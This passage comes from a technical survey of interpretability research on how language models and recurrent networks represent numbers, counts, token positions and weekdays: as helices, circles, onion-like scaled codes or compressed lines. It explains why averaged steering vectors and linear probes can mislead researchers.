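Steering with the averaged vector also fails. Adding v to the activation for 3 moves it up to the height of 4 but leaves it at the angle of 3, so it is still closer to 3 than to 4. Adding 5v should give 8, but the result is midway between 3 and 13 and farther from 8 than from either. Adding 6v should give 9, but the result is closest to 13. If later layers respond to the nearest number, the output moves in jumps of ten, and an experimenter who checks only whether it increased will count many of these jumps as successes.

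### More circles, fewer exact matches

Each further circle adds a term, 4Rᵢ² sin²(πk/Tᵢ), to the squared length of the displacement. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, all four terms are zero only when the step is a multiple of 100. If c is 1 and every radius is 5, the cosine between the displacement and the axis is 0.08 for a step of 1, 0.33 for 5, 0.96 for 10 and 0.98 for 50.

In GPT-J, the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, circles with longer periods tended to be larger. Raising the radius of the 100-number circle to 20 in the example lowers the cosine for a step of ten to 0.63. The larger radius also makes the average displacement a poor estimate of the axis direction for some data sets. The numbers from 0 to 50 cover only half of that circle, so their average one-step displacement points 39 degrees away from the axis.

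The axis is hard to estimate from such data. Between 0 and 99, the functions a and sin(2πa/100) have a correlation of −0.78, so a regression can partly substitute one for the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that nearly all the fitted directions were perpendicular, but the directions for these two functions were a notable exception. The formulas above are only approximate when these directions aren't perpendicular.

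### Evidence from 10,000 additions

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

They first fed GPT-J the numbers 0 to 360 and examined the activations after its first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves of different periods, showed strong waves at periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100. They concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space, so they limited their study to numbers below 100. A displacement from 95 to 105 would therefore miss its prediction because it crosses between the two spaces, whether or not the numbers lie on circles.

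The Fourier evidence is suggestive at best. The period-2 wave disappeared when the analysis used 361 numbers instead of 360, and period 100 was included partly because people write numbers in base 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) shows similar waves in the input vectors of Llama 3 70B and OLMo2 13B.

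A representation can show a peak without being usable. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from its number vectors better than chance. For the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The wave shows only that the averages for the ten last digits differ, and in the LSTM the vectors varied too much around those averages for the probe to detect the difference.

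Patching gives better evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a problem such as a′ + b, replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's fitted activation for a, and measured how far the logit for the answer to a + b rose. They compared this with inserting the real activation for a, its first nine principal components, a fit with circles but no line, and a ninth-degree polynomial. For GPT-J, the average rises at the best layer were:

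| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

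For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, while the polynomial recovers 37%. The polynomial can fit a straight line or a gentle curve, but it cannot bend often enough to follow a wave that repeats ten times between 0 and 99.

Removing the line from the helix worsens the result by only 0.38. By this measure, the direction that an averaged displacement test would clearly confirm contributes little to GPT-J's addition. The model may still use a number's size, because the circle of period 100 makes less than one full turn between 0 and 99 and can encode size by itself.

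A formula with nine adjustable directions might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark refitted it after shuffling the order of the numbers. The shuffled helix had no useful effect when patched in. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%. These predictions still worked better than the principal components. Removing the helix's directions from the activation impaired the model's addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

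The helix did worse than the principal components on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. Division is the most informative of these, because the smooth polynomial did just as well as the helix there. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number representations may have structure the helix leaves out. They also propose that the models add by rotating the helices for a and b into one for a + b, but they could not isolate that computation. Feucht and colleagues showed that a model can represent months on a circle without using the circle to compute its answer.

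### A line, a circle for each digit, and a helix

Two other studies of this question reached different answers. Zhu, Dai and Sui (*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, 2024) trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B to read numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Levy and Geva (*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, 2024) concluded that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each digit on a separate circle.

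The predictions of Zhu and colleagues' probes correlated very closely with the true numbers, and a more flexible nonlinear probe did no better. But the probes predicted the logarithm of the number, so a constant displacement would correspond to multiplying the number by a fixed factor, such as two, rather than adding a fixed amount. A high correlation is also easy to get because the numbers span a wide range. If numbers are drawn evenly within each length, a probe that uses only the number of digits explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. Fewer than half of the predictions from Zhu and colleagues' probes were within 1% of the correct value.

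Their steering experiment was similarly lenient. They added the probe's direction to Mistral-7B's activations in layers 14 to 19 and counted any increase in the answer as a success. The answer increased 73% of the time. Another of their experiments fits a digit code better. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, and when they replaced the activation at the 7 in 5678 with the one from 9999, the model gave the answer for 5698, in which only that digit is different.

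Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit and combined the readings, which recovered the entire number for 91% of the held-out numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes for digits in most other bases recovered fewer than 20% of the numbers, and a single circular probe for the whole number, up to 2,000, recovered fewer than 1%. They then moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add five to that digit, and asked Llama for the number plus zero. Llama gave the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close to it. Steering along a line towards a specific number worked less than 1% of the time.

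All of these results could come from a helix. A linear probe measures position along the axis, regardless of the number of turns. A circular probe of period 10 measures the angle, which gives the last digit, regardless of position along the axis. Both probes can therefore succeed on the same activations. The angle on the large circle of period 100 also roughly matches the angle on a circle for the tens digit. The first increases by 3.6 degrees with every number, whereas the second would stay constant for nine steps and then increase by 36 degrees on the tenth.

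A line can fit a model's representations of numbers well even when the model needs more than a line to do arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, then tried adding numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums below 100, fewer than 20% of the results were nearest to the right answer, while GPT-J got over 80% right. A low rate is expected even with so good a fit. Between 0 and 99, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of 1.6, which grows to about 2.2 when two positions are added. If the errors are normally distributed, the sums land within half a unit of the right answer about 18% of the time.

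Models' errors are also better explained by cycles than by a plain line. GPT-J's wrong answers were ten too low in 46% of cases and ten too high in 28%. Levy and Geva found that Llama's errors on sums of seven numbers were mostly exact multiples of 10 or 100. In the four-circle example with equal radii, numbers that differ by ten are 10.5 apart in activation space and neighbouring numbers are 12.0 apart, so a slightly noisy reading would be more likely to confuse 43 with 53 than with 44.

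Levy and Geva's digit edits may have succeeded only partly because the model also represents a number's size separately. Reversing the tens digit of 375 would leave that size at 375, so the edited activation would hold two conflicting values. They allow for this, and also for the possibility that some of the information had already been passed on by layer 3, where they made the edit. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports a related problem with swapping vectors for the last digit. The last digit often changed as intended but the result was ten too high, which the paper attributes to a bias toward larger numbers in the component it tested.

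Measuring the length of steps between consecutive numbers would distinguish a helix from independent digit circles. On a helix, all these steps have the same length. With digit circles of equal size, the step from 19 to 20 should be 1.41 times as long as the step from 20 to 21, because it changes two digits instead of one.

A third candidate is a compressed line, on which larger numbers sit closer together. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the distances between 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Differences in logarithm predicted these distances much better than ordinary differences did. At the best Llama layers, they explained 83 to 88% of the variation, compared with 14 to 32% for ordinary differences. Cacioli argues that the earlier studies disagree because of their methods, since a logarithmic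 curve looks straight to a probe over a short range. This is correct but leaves out the effect of which numbers were tested. The helix was hard to see because 16 of the 26 numbers are multiples of ten, and circles of period 2, 5 and 10 contribute nothing to the distances between those.

### Ribbons and rotated copies

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared a line, a circle, a helix and three other shapes on the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied. They fitted each shape to 1,457 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and data preparation, using a score that rewards fit and penalises unused flexibility. A "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value, scored best in 1,208 cases. A torus, which combines two circles, scored best in 230, the plain helix in two and the line in none.

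This is strong evidence against a line, but weaker evidence against the generalized helix, because the competing helix had only one circle. The study also measured activations at the equals sign, where the model prepares its answer, and many of the quantities were digits and carries. Many of the shapes may not belong to the quantity under study. Removing related quantities from the activations reduced the advantage of the ribbon or torus over a smooth curve in 81% of the 1,330 cases tested.

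On a ribbon, the length of a one-step displacement depends on where it starts, and the movements across the axis no longer cancel exactly over a turn. The average displacement therefore tilts off the axis by the amount the radius grows with each step.

A representation may keep its shape but change its orientation between input formats. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma4-12B sums as text and as pictures, and compared the displacements for the same change of answer, such as from 52 to 71. For each format, they found 22 directions in which swapping the activation swapped the model's answer. Using one format's directions in the other recovered only 53% of the effect. Rotating and rescaling the displacements raised this to 91%. The displacements for pictures were about 0.65 times as long as those for text. A vector v estimated from text would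 therefore have the wrong direction and length for pictures, even though the numbers are arranged in nearly the same way in both formats.

Juan and colleagues also asked how much of the effect came from circles. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 directions that best matched the Fourier waves recovered about 84% of the effect. In Gemma, 11 such directions recovered 23% and the other 11 only 7%, and recovering the full effect required both sets. The helix evidently describes some models better than others.

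With longer numbers, the model writes its answer digit by digit, and the arrangement changes again. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. In its last layer, activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write, and within each cluster they form strands according to the carry from the columns to the right. Their plots mainly use a method that distorts distances, so they are unreliable for judging displacement lengths. But the plots suggest that raising the total by one could leave an activation in its cluster or move it to another, depending on the digits.

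### Counting characters to the end of a line

Curves like these also occur when the text doesn't mention a number. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

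Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six principal components to capture 95% of the curve's variance, and in the first three it resembled a helix. As two counts move apart, the cosine between their average activations falls below zero and then rises again. Yet a linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which would ordinarily be taken as evidence that the counts lie along a straight line.

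They suggest two reasons for the curve. The first is that a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without the activations growing large, while a line would have to either pack 150 counts very close together or spread them over a very long distance. The second is that a curve can be rotated. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that compare positions in the text, rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a line width a few characters larger. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full.

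To test whether the model uses the curve, they first removed the subspace that contains it. Predictions suffered badly only where the next item should have been a line break. They then took a prompt that stood at 42 characters and changed the count directly:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

Applying this intervention in three early layers, at the last two positions and only within the six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Like ordinary steering, the intervention adds a displacement, but Gurnee and colleagues computed a separate displacement for each pair of counts instead of multiplying one vector by c − 42.

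*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small network as it learned the same task. The counting curve appeared around when the network began to place line breaks accurately. Removing the curve's subspace had no effect early in training and did more and more damage as the curve formed.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its representations of character counts closer to an ideal helix, without correcting its output. Its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. A similar experiment with circles raised accuracy on questions about months from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they copied only the resulting circles into the original model, accuracy reached just 37.3%, so the training must have improved something besides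 the circles it targeted.

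## Items coded by size: the direction is right and the length is wrong

On a circle or a helix, the direction of the displacement for a given change depends on the starting value. In small recurrent networks, the direction can stay the same while the length depends on which item in a sequence changes. A *recurrent network* reads its input one token at a time and updates a single activation vector, called its *state*, after each token. To repeat a sequence from memory, it has to hold all the tokens and their order in that vector. Csordás and colleagues found that small networks do this by adding each token to the state at a different size, which they call an *onion representation*. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and the size of its contribution indicates its position. The network recovers the tokens by peeling off layers, starting with the largest.

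### Three tokens in one vector

Suppose every token has a vector of length 1 and the vectors of different tokens are perpendicular. A toy network adds the first token at full size, the second at a quarter and the third at a sixteenth. After it has read C, D and A, its state is

h = C + D/4 + A/16

To repeat the sequence, the network picks the token with the largest share of the state, which is C. It outputs C and subtracts it, leaving D/4 + A/16. D is now the largest, so the network outputs D and subtracts D/4, leaving A/16. This also works when tokens repeat. The sequence C, C, A gives a state of 1.25C + A/16, and after the first subtraction C is still the largest.

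The sizes have to fall quickly enough for this to work. If each token's scale is γ times the one before, the later tokens can add up to γ/(1 − γ) times the current one, which is below 1 only if γ is below one half. Csordás and colleagues trained a toy network with γ = 0.4 five times, and all five versions repeated their validation sequences perfectly. The ninth token in such a network has a scale of only 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how much the network can store.

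An onion representation is not linear even in the wider sense that Olah defends. The state is a sum of vectors, but a longer vector indicates an earlier token rather than a stronger feature.

### A shift of average length

Replacing A with B moves the toy network's state by B − A if A is the first token, by (B − A)/4 if it is the second, and by (B − A)/16 if it is the third. The cosine between any two of these displacements is 1. Their average is about 0.44 · (B − A), which has the right direction but the wrong length for all three positions.

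| Position of A | Average shift ÷ correct shift | Original sequence | Intended output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | A, C, D | B, C, D | A, B, C |
| 2 | 1.75 | C, A, D | C, B, D | C, B, B |
| 3 | 7 | C, D, A | C, D, B | C, B, D |

At position 3 the shift is seven times too long, which disrupts the other tokens. The edited state is C + 0.25D − 0.38A + 0.44B. The network correctly outputs C first, but B is now larger than D and comes out second. The network then subtracts 0.25B, the amount that belongs to position 2. This leaves B at 0.19 and D at 0.25, so D comes out third. At position 1 the shift is less than half the length the edit needs. A is still larger than B, at 0.56 to 0.44, so A comes out first. B comes second, C moves to third and D drops out.

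Whether the shift succeeds depends heavily on the scoring rule. If the experimenter counts any output that contains B, the shift succeeds at all three positions. If the edited position has to hold B, the shift succeeds only at position 2, and if the whole sequence has to be right, it never succeeds. Averaging the displacements separately for each position would have avoided the problem, because the test passes exactly within each position.

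A displacement along B − A doesn't show what kind of change occurred. Swapping the first two tokens of A, B, C moves the state by 0.75 · (B − A), in the same direction as replacing A with B.

### Three hypotheses about one task

Csordás and colleagues trained *gated recurrent units* (GRUs) to repeat sequences of one to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. While repeating, the network receives each token it has just produced as its next input. Networks with a state of 48 numbers, called units, repeated 95% of the test sequences exactly. Networks with 64 units repeated 97%, and those with 128 or more repeated 100%.

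They first supposed that a network stores the token at each position in a separate linear subspace, meaning a separate set of directions. To test this, they searched for a rotation of the state that would put different positions into different coordinates. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from one run into another and checked whether the output changed at exactly those positions. It did in networks with 512 or 1,024 units, but the test failed in the smallest networks.

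Next they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would suit a network that receives its own output, because it could find the pair that begins with the token it has just produced and output the second token. Sequences with repeated tokens would need a further mechanism. Copying pairs worked well with 256 or more units and about half the time with 128, but it still failed with 48 and 64.

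The third idea came from looking at the gates. A GRU updates its state by the rule

new state = (1 − z) · old state + z · new content

where the gate z has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. In the 1,024-unit network, different coordinates shut sharply at different positions, which leaves each token in coordinates of its own. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together. Gradual closing is enough to produce an onion. Suppose the gate is 0.8 for the first token, 1/6 for the second and 0.04 for the third. The first token enters at 0.8 and the two later updates shrink it to 0.64, while the second token ends at 0.16 and the third at 0.04. Each is a quarter the size of the one before.

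To test the onion hypothesis, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for every token and replaced A with B at position j by

new state = state + s(j) ⊙ (B − A), where s(j) = g · γʲ + β · j + b

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and g, γ, β and b each have one learned number per coordinate. The accuracies of the three interventions, averaged over five training runs, were:

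| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The single-token test was the hardest because it exchanged about half of the positions at once, while the other two tests changed one token at a time. But a network with a separate subspace for every token would also pass the pair test, so the result of 0.01 for pairs at 64 units is evidence against both linear hypotheses.

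Accuracy fell to 21% in a control that fixed γ and β at 1. This removes the exponential decay, but the shift still varies because β · j grows with position. The control therefore shows that the sizes have to follow roughly the right pattern, but not how badly a constant shift would perform.

### Why ordinary probes fail

A linear probe recovered the full sequence from the 64-unit state only 1% of the time, and a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer did so 4% of the time. Yet the network repeated 97% of sequences from the same state. A researcher with only these probes would have concluded that the state no longer contained the sequence.

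In the toy network, a linear probe that measures how much of B the state contains cannot tell whether B is the second token. If B is second, the reading is 0.25, 0.31, 1.25 or 1.31, depending on whether B also stands first or third. If B is not second, the reading is 0, 0.06, 1 or 1.06. The two sets alternate as the reading increases, so no single threshold separates them. A nonlinear probe could in principle learn the alternation, but with nine positions it would have to do so at nine different scales.

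Csordás and colleagues also trained probes that produce one token at a time. A GRU probe that received its own previous output recovered 98% of sequences, and one without that feedback recovered 25%. A probe designed for onion representations, which picks the most likely token, subtracts its scaled vector and repeats, recovered 97%.

To check whether the ordinary probes were too weak, they trained 64-unit networks that never received their own output and so could not peel. The linear probe recovered 89% of these networks' sequences, and the nonlinear probe recovered 95%. Copying token-pair subspaces worked 95% of the time, so the search can find subspaces in a state this small when they exist.

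### An onion edit also fits a linear code

At 1,024 units the onion intervention reached 94%, although copying single-token subspaces worked perfectly there. It could do this because the scale s(j) has a separate value for every coordinate. For example, suppose a state has four coordinates, with the first token stored in the first two and the second token in the last two. If the learned vector for A is (a₁, a₂, a₁, a₂), and every other token's vector repeats in the same way, then the onion formula with s(1) = (1, 1, 0, 0) and s(2) = (0, 0, 1, 1) edits either token perfectly, even though the network codes position purely by location. Csordás and colleagues think something similar happens in their large networks, where coordinates shut one after another and a mixture of decay rates can imitate the pattern.

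The onion probe is no more decisive. It recovered 96% of sequences from the 64-unit networks without feedback, which had linear codes. The case for an onion therefore rests on the onion intervention succeeding where the linear interventions and probes fail, and only the smallest networks meet that condition. (A formula with this many adjustable scales can fit a good deal.)

Comparing displacements could distinguish the two codes more directly. In the four-coordinate example, replacing A with B in the first position and in the second gives two perpendicular displacements of equal length. In the toy onion, the same two replacements give parallel displacements, one four times as long as the other. Csordás and colleagues did not report these angles. Even their 64-unit networks may not keep the direction exactly constant, since each coordinate can decay at its own rate. If one coordinate shrinks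 to a half at each position and another to a quarter, a displacement that is equal in both at the first position will have turned by 31 degrees at the third.

### Shrinking and turning at once

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) measured such angles in an LSTM, another gated recurrent network. It had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as strings of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. They subtracted the state before each phoneme from the state after it. The resulting vectors grew shorter over the course of the word, as they would in an onion representation. Their length stayed flat in untrained networks of the same design, so the decline is learned.

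The direction also changed with position. Two occurrences of the same phoneme had similar vectors when they were close together and nearly perpendicular ones when they were far apart. So a displacement measured on the first phoneme would point in roughly the right direction for the second but be of little use near the end of a long word. Momeni and colleagues call this combination of shrinking and turning a *spiral*.

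They tested it by editing the state so that the network would say the word with one phoneme replaced. When the target was a made-up word, the onion formula succeeded 63% of the time and a spiral formula 72%. Copying a separate subspace for each position never succeeded. The onion and spiral formulas did about equally well on the first few phonemes, but the onion formula's accuracy dropped sharply from the fourth on. The spiral formula has fewer learned numbers, so extra flexibility does not explain its advantage. Even when Momeni and colleagues learned a separate scaling for every position, with no pattern imposed, the edits succeeded only about 78% of the time.

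Testing only on real English words could easily have hidden the difference, because both formulas scored over 99% when the starting word and the target were real. The decoder was trained on those words, so it can probably recover from an imprecise edit. Consistent with this, the spiral's accuracy on altered words rose from 72% to 87% when Momeni and colleagues excluded targets containing three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the training words.

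These results all come from a single trained network. In recordings from human auditory cortex, Momeni and colleagues also found that size declines across the phonemes of a word, but they had too few repetitions of the same phonemes to look for rotation.

### Transformers and state-space models

Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers, the networks behind most language models, could also learn onion representations, but they did not test this. Their larger networks used separate subspaces when they had room, but the researchers argue that a large language model may also lack room because it has to represent a huge number of features in comparatively few dimensions. However, an onion gives access to items only in order or in reverse, and a transformer has less need to store several tokens in one vector because it keeps an activation for every position.

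*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) examines a case in GPT-2 small where coding by size looked likely. Five attention heads in early layers write the current position in the text into the activation. Three of them attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and their attention to it rises or falls steadily as the text goes on. The marker always supplies the same vector, so these heads could encode position by how much of that vector they write.

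Adler and colleagues subtracted each head's average output and measured the length of the part that varied with position. This length had a rank correlation with position of at most 0.31. The coordinate along the main axis had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, moving steadily through zero from positive to negative or the reverse. The length was therefore smallest in the middle of the text and larger at both ends, so it could not distinguish early positions from late ones. A second coordinate traced an arc. Adler and colleagues conclude that the heads code position by location along a smooth two-dimensional curve, not by size. Later layers evidently use this signal, because removing it from the five heads' outputs raised the model's prediction loss 38 times as much as control removals did.

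The contrast between size and location depends partly on where one measures length from. Before the average is subtracted, the vector that such a head takes from the marker changes length with position. Subtracting the average doesn't change the displacements, because it cancels, and their main component points in one constant direction. A single quantity coded by length along one axis is a number line. In an onion, several tokens share the same axis and only their sizes distinguish them. Adler and colleagues' result rules out coding by size for the current position in these heads, but it leaves open whether transformers ever stack several items in this way.

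Length also carries little information about grammar. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) trained probes to identify parts of speech from Pythia-410M's activations. Probes given only an activation's direction were right 79.9% of the time on average, compared with 26.1% for probes given only its length, which were close to chance in the middle layers.

State-space models are more like GRUs, because they compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state. *Positional Encoding Helps Recurrent Neural Networks Handle a Large Vocabulary* (2024) trained a GRU, an LSTM and a state-space model to return a list of integers in reverse order, a task that would suit an onion representation. It compared their errors but did not test how they stored the list. Whether state-space models learn onion representations seems to be an open question.

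### One quantity, unevenly spaced

Displacements can also share a direction but differ in length for a simpler reason. The values of a single quantity may lie on a straight line with uneven gaps:

a(z) = b + f(z) · v

Here f rises with z, but not at a constant rate. If f is the base-10 logarithm and v has length 1, adding 10 to z moves the activation by 0.30 when z starts at 10, by 0.041 when it starts at 100, and by 0.0044 when it starts at 990. The average of all such steps between 10 and 1,000 is 0.020. This average step always points in the right direction, but it is 15 times too short at the bottom of the range and almost five times too long at the top.

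Replacing z with its logarithm fixes this completely, because equal ratios then give equal displacements. Rescaling the tokens would not fix an onion representation, because the length of the displacement depends on which position changes, regardless of the token it holds. A shift that is too long gives a wrong value of the quantity on an uneven line, but it corrupts other items in an onion representation.

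Numbers in language models are the best-studied candidate for an unevenly spaced line. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models numbers clustered around successive powers of ten and projected the activations onto their first principal component. They estimated the ratio of each gap between clusters to the one before. The ratio would be 10 on an evenly spaced number line and 1 on a logarithmic one. They found values between 0.54 and 1.33, which suggests strong compression.

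A second method, based on the direction that best matched the numbers' actual values, gave different ratios on the same six models, from 1.15 to about 15, with the highest of them very uncertain. If the numbers lay on one straight line, both methods would find that line and agree on the spacing. The first principal component also captured only 31 to 60% of the spread. Text length may explain some of the apparent compression, because random letter strings of matching lengths gave ratios of 0.53 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.60 in Mistral-7B, with their order well preserved.

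Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, provide further evidence that models don't represent size along a simple line. They sorted numbers in web text by order of magnitude and computed a centroid for each order in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. If the centroids lay on a logarithmic line, the first principal component would explain nearly all the variance between them. It explained 40 to 62%, and the centroids showed no clear order when plotted. For the depth of nested brackets, one component explained over 90%. But in the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 stood apart while depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical directions, so much of that figure probably reflects the gap between text outside brackets and text inside them.

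A linear probe can still read the size of a number. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) recovered numbers from Mistral-7B by predicting their logarithms, with a median error of 2.3% on simple prompts and 19% on scientific papers. A probe trained only on ordinary numerals or only on scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10², did much worse on the other, but one trained on both worked well. These results, like those from Zhu and colleagues' probes, are consistent with either a line or a helix.

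Cacioli's distance measurements favoured logarithmic spacing at every layer tested. He also checked whether models use this spacing. He estimated the direction that best predicts a number's logarithm, shifted activations along it, and asked the model which of two quantities was larger. In layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, the shift changed the probability of the answer by about 3 percentage points, four times as much as shifts in random directions. In layer 23, where the spacing was closest to logarithmic, the shift had barely more effect than a random one. The later layers may not use the spacing for this comparison, or they may read it in a way that a straight shift does not affect. He also estimated the direction from only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many other directions would have fitted the data equally well.

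With calendar years, compression can even reverse the displacement. *The Other Mind* (2025) examined neurons that respond to years in ten open models and found that their average activity roughly followed the logarithm of the distance from 2025, more clearly in the larger models. In a network that coded only this distance, moving from 1990 to 2000 and moving from 2050 to 2060 would shift the activation in opposite directions. The average shift for a forward step, taken over a range centred on 2025, would be zero.

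## Straight and curved interventions compared

To change Monday into Thursday inside a model, an experimenter can move the activation from Monday's centroid to Thursday's. *Linear steering* moves it in a straight line, while *manifold steering* follows a fitted curve that passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Both paths end at the same point, so they produce the same output there whatever the shape of the representation. Comparing only those final outputs therefore can't show whether the days lie on a curve.

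### Two paths with the same ends

Wurgaft and colleagues write the two paths as

straight: π(t) = (1 − t) · h₀ + t · h₁

curved: π(t) = s((1 − t) · u₀ + t · u₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the two centroids, and t runs from 0 to 1. The function s maps a coordinate u, such as a position in the week, to an activation on the fitted curve. Since s(u₀) = h₀ and s(u₁) = h₁, both formulas give h₁ when t is 1.

Straight and curved paths also end at the same point when steering starts from a single prompt's activation. Gupta and colleagues add s(u) minus the centroid for the prompt's own day, which is an ordinary difference of means whenever u is the position of a weekday. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along both kinds of path in four tasks. The average probability of the target answer at the end was identical for the two paths in every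 task: 0.049 for weekdays, 0.128 for months, 0.060 for letters and 0.138 for ages. The character-count edits by Gurnee and colleagues likewise aren't evidence that a curved path works better, since a straight one would have ended at the same averages.

The two methods can differ at intermediate points, beyond the endpoint, and when the experimenter measures a vector from one starting point and reuses it from another. The table shows these cases for a change from Monday to Thursday. It compares days on an evenly spaced line, where both methods agree, with days on an ideal circle of radius R. Each activation counts as the day nearest to it.

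| Comparison | Line, either method | Circle, straight path | Circle, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the endpoint | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday |
| Halfway | Between Tuesday and Wednesday | Between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.22R from the centre | Between Tuesday and Wednesday, R from the centre |
| Twice as far | Sunday | Thursday, 2.9R from the centre | Sunday |
| Same change applied to Tuesday | Friday | Thursday | Friday |

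On the circle, the straight path reads as Monday for the first 36% of its length, as Tuesday and Wednesday for 14% each, and as Thursday for the last 36%. On the curve, Tuesday and Wednesday each take up a third. The straight path also crosses Tuesday and Wednesday near the centre of the circle, where the activation only weakly indicates any one day. The straight path never reaches Friday, however far the experimenter extends it past Thursday.

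On the toy helix, a step of ten is the same vector everywhere, so reusing it at other starting points would not reveal the curve, but testing points partway along the step would. On a straight line with uneven gaps, the two paths cover the same points at different speeds, so the outputs would change at different times, but neither path would leave the line.

The difference between straight and curved steering also depends on the choice of endpoints. The distance around the circle is 1.03 times the straight distance for neighbouring days and 1.38 times for days three apart. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which applies curved steering to personas, states that on a surface, curved steering has the greatest advantage where this ratio is high, and the two methods are equivalent where the surface is locally flat. An experiment that steers only between neighbouring days could therefore find no difference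 between the methods even if the representation is strongly curved.

### Matching a curve in the activations to a curve in the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice. They took activations from the last position in layer 28, near the end of the network, and joined the centroids for the answers with a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve that passes through every centroid. They closed the curve into a loop for weekdays and months and left it open for letters and ages.

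They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each question they recorded the probability of every answer, with one extra category for all other words, and averaged these probabilities by correct answer. Then they took the square root of each average. The ordinary distance between two lists of these square roots, divided by √2, is the *Hellinger distance*. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when no answer has a nonzero probability in both. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on its answer and much of the rest on neighbouring days.

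Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations had lower correlations with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters, and 0.36 for ages.

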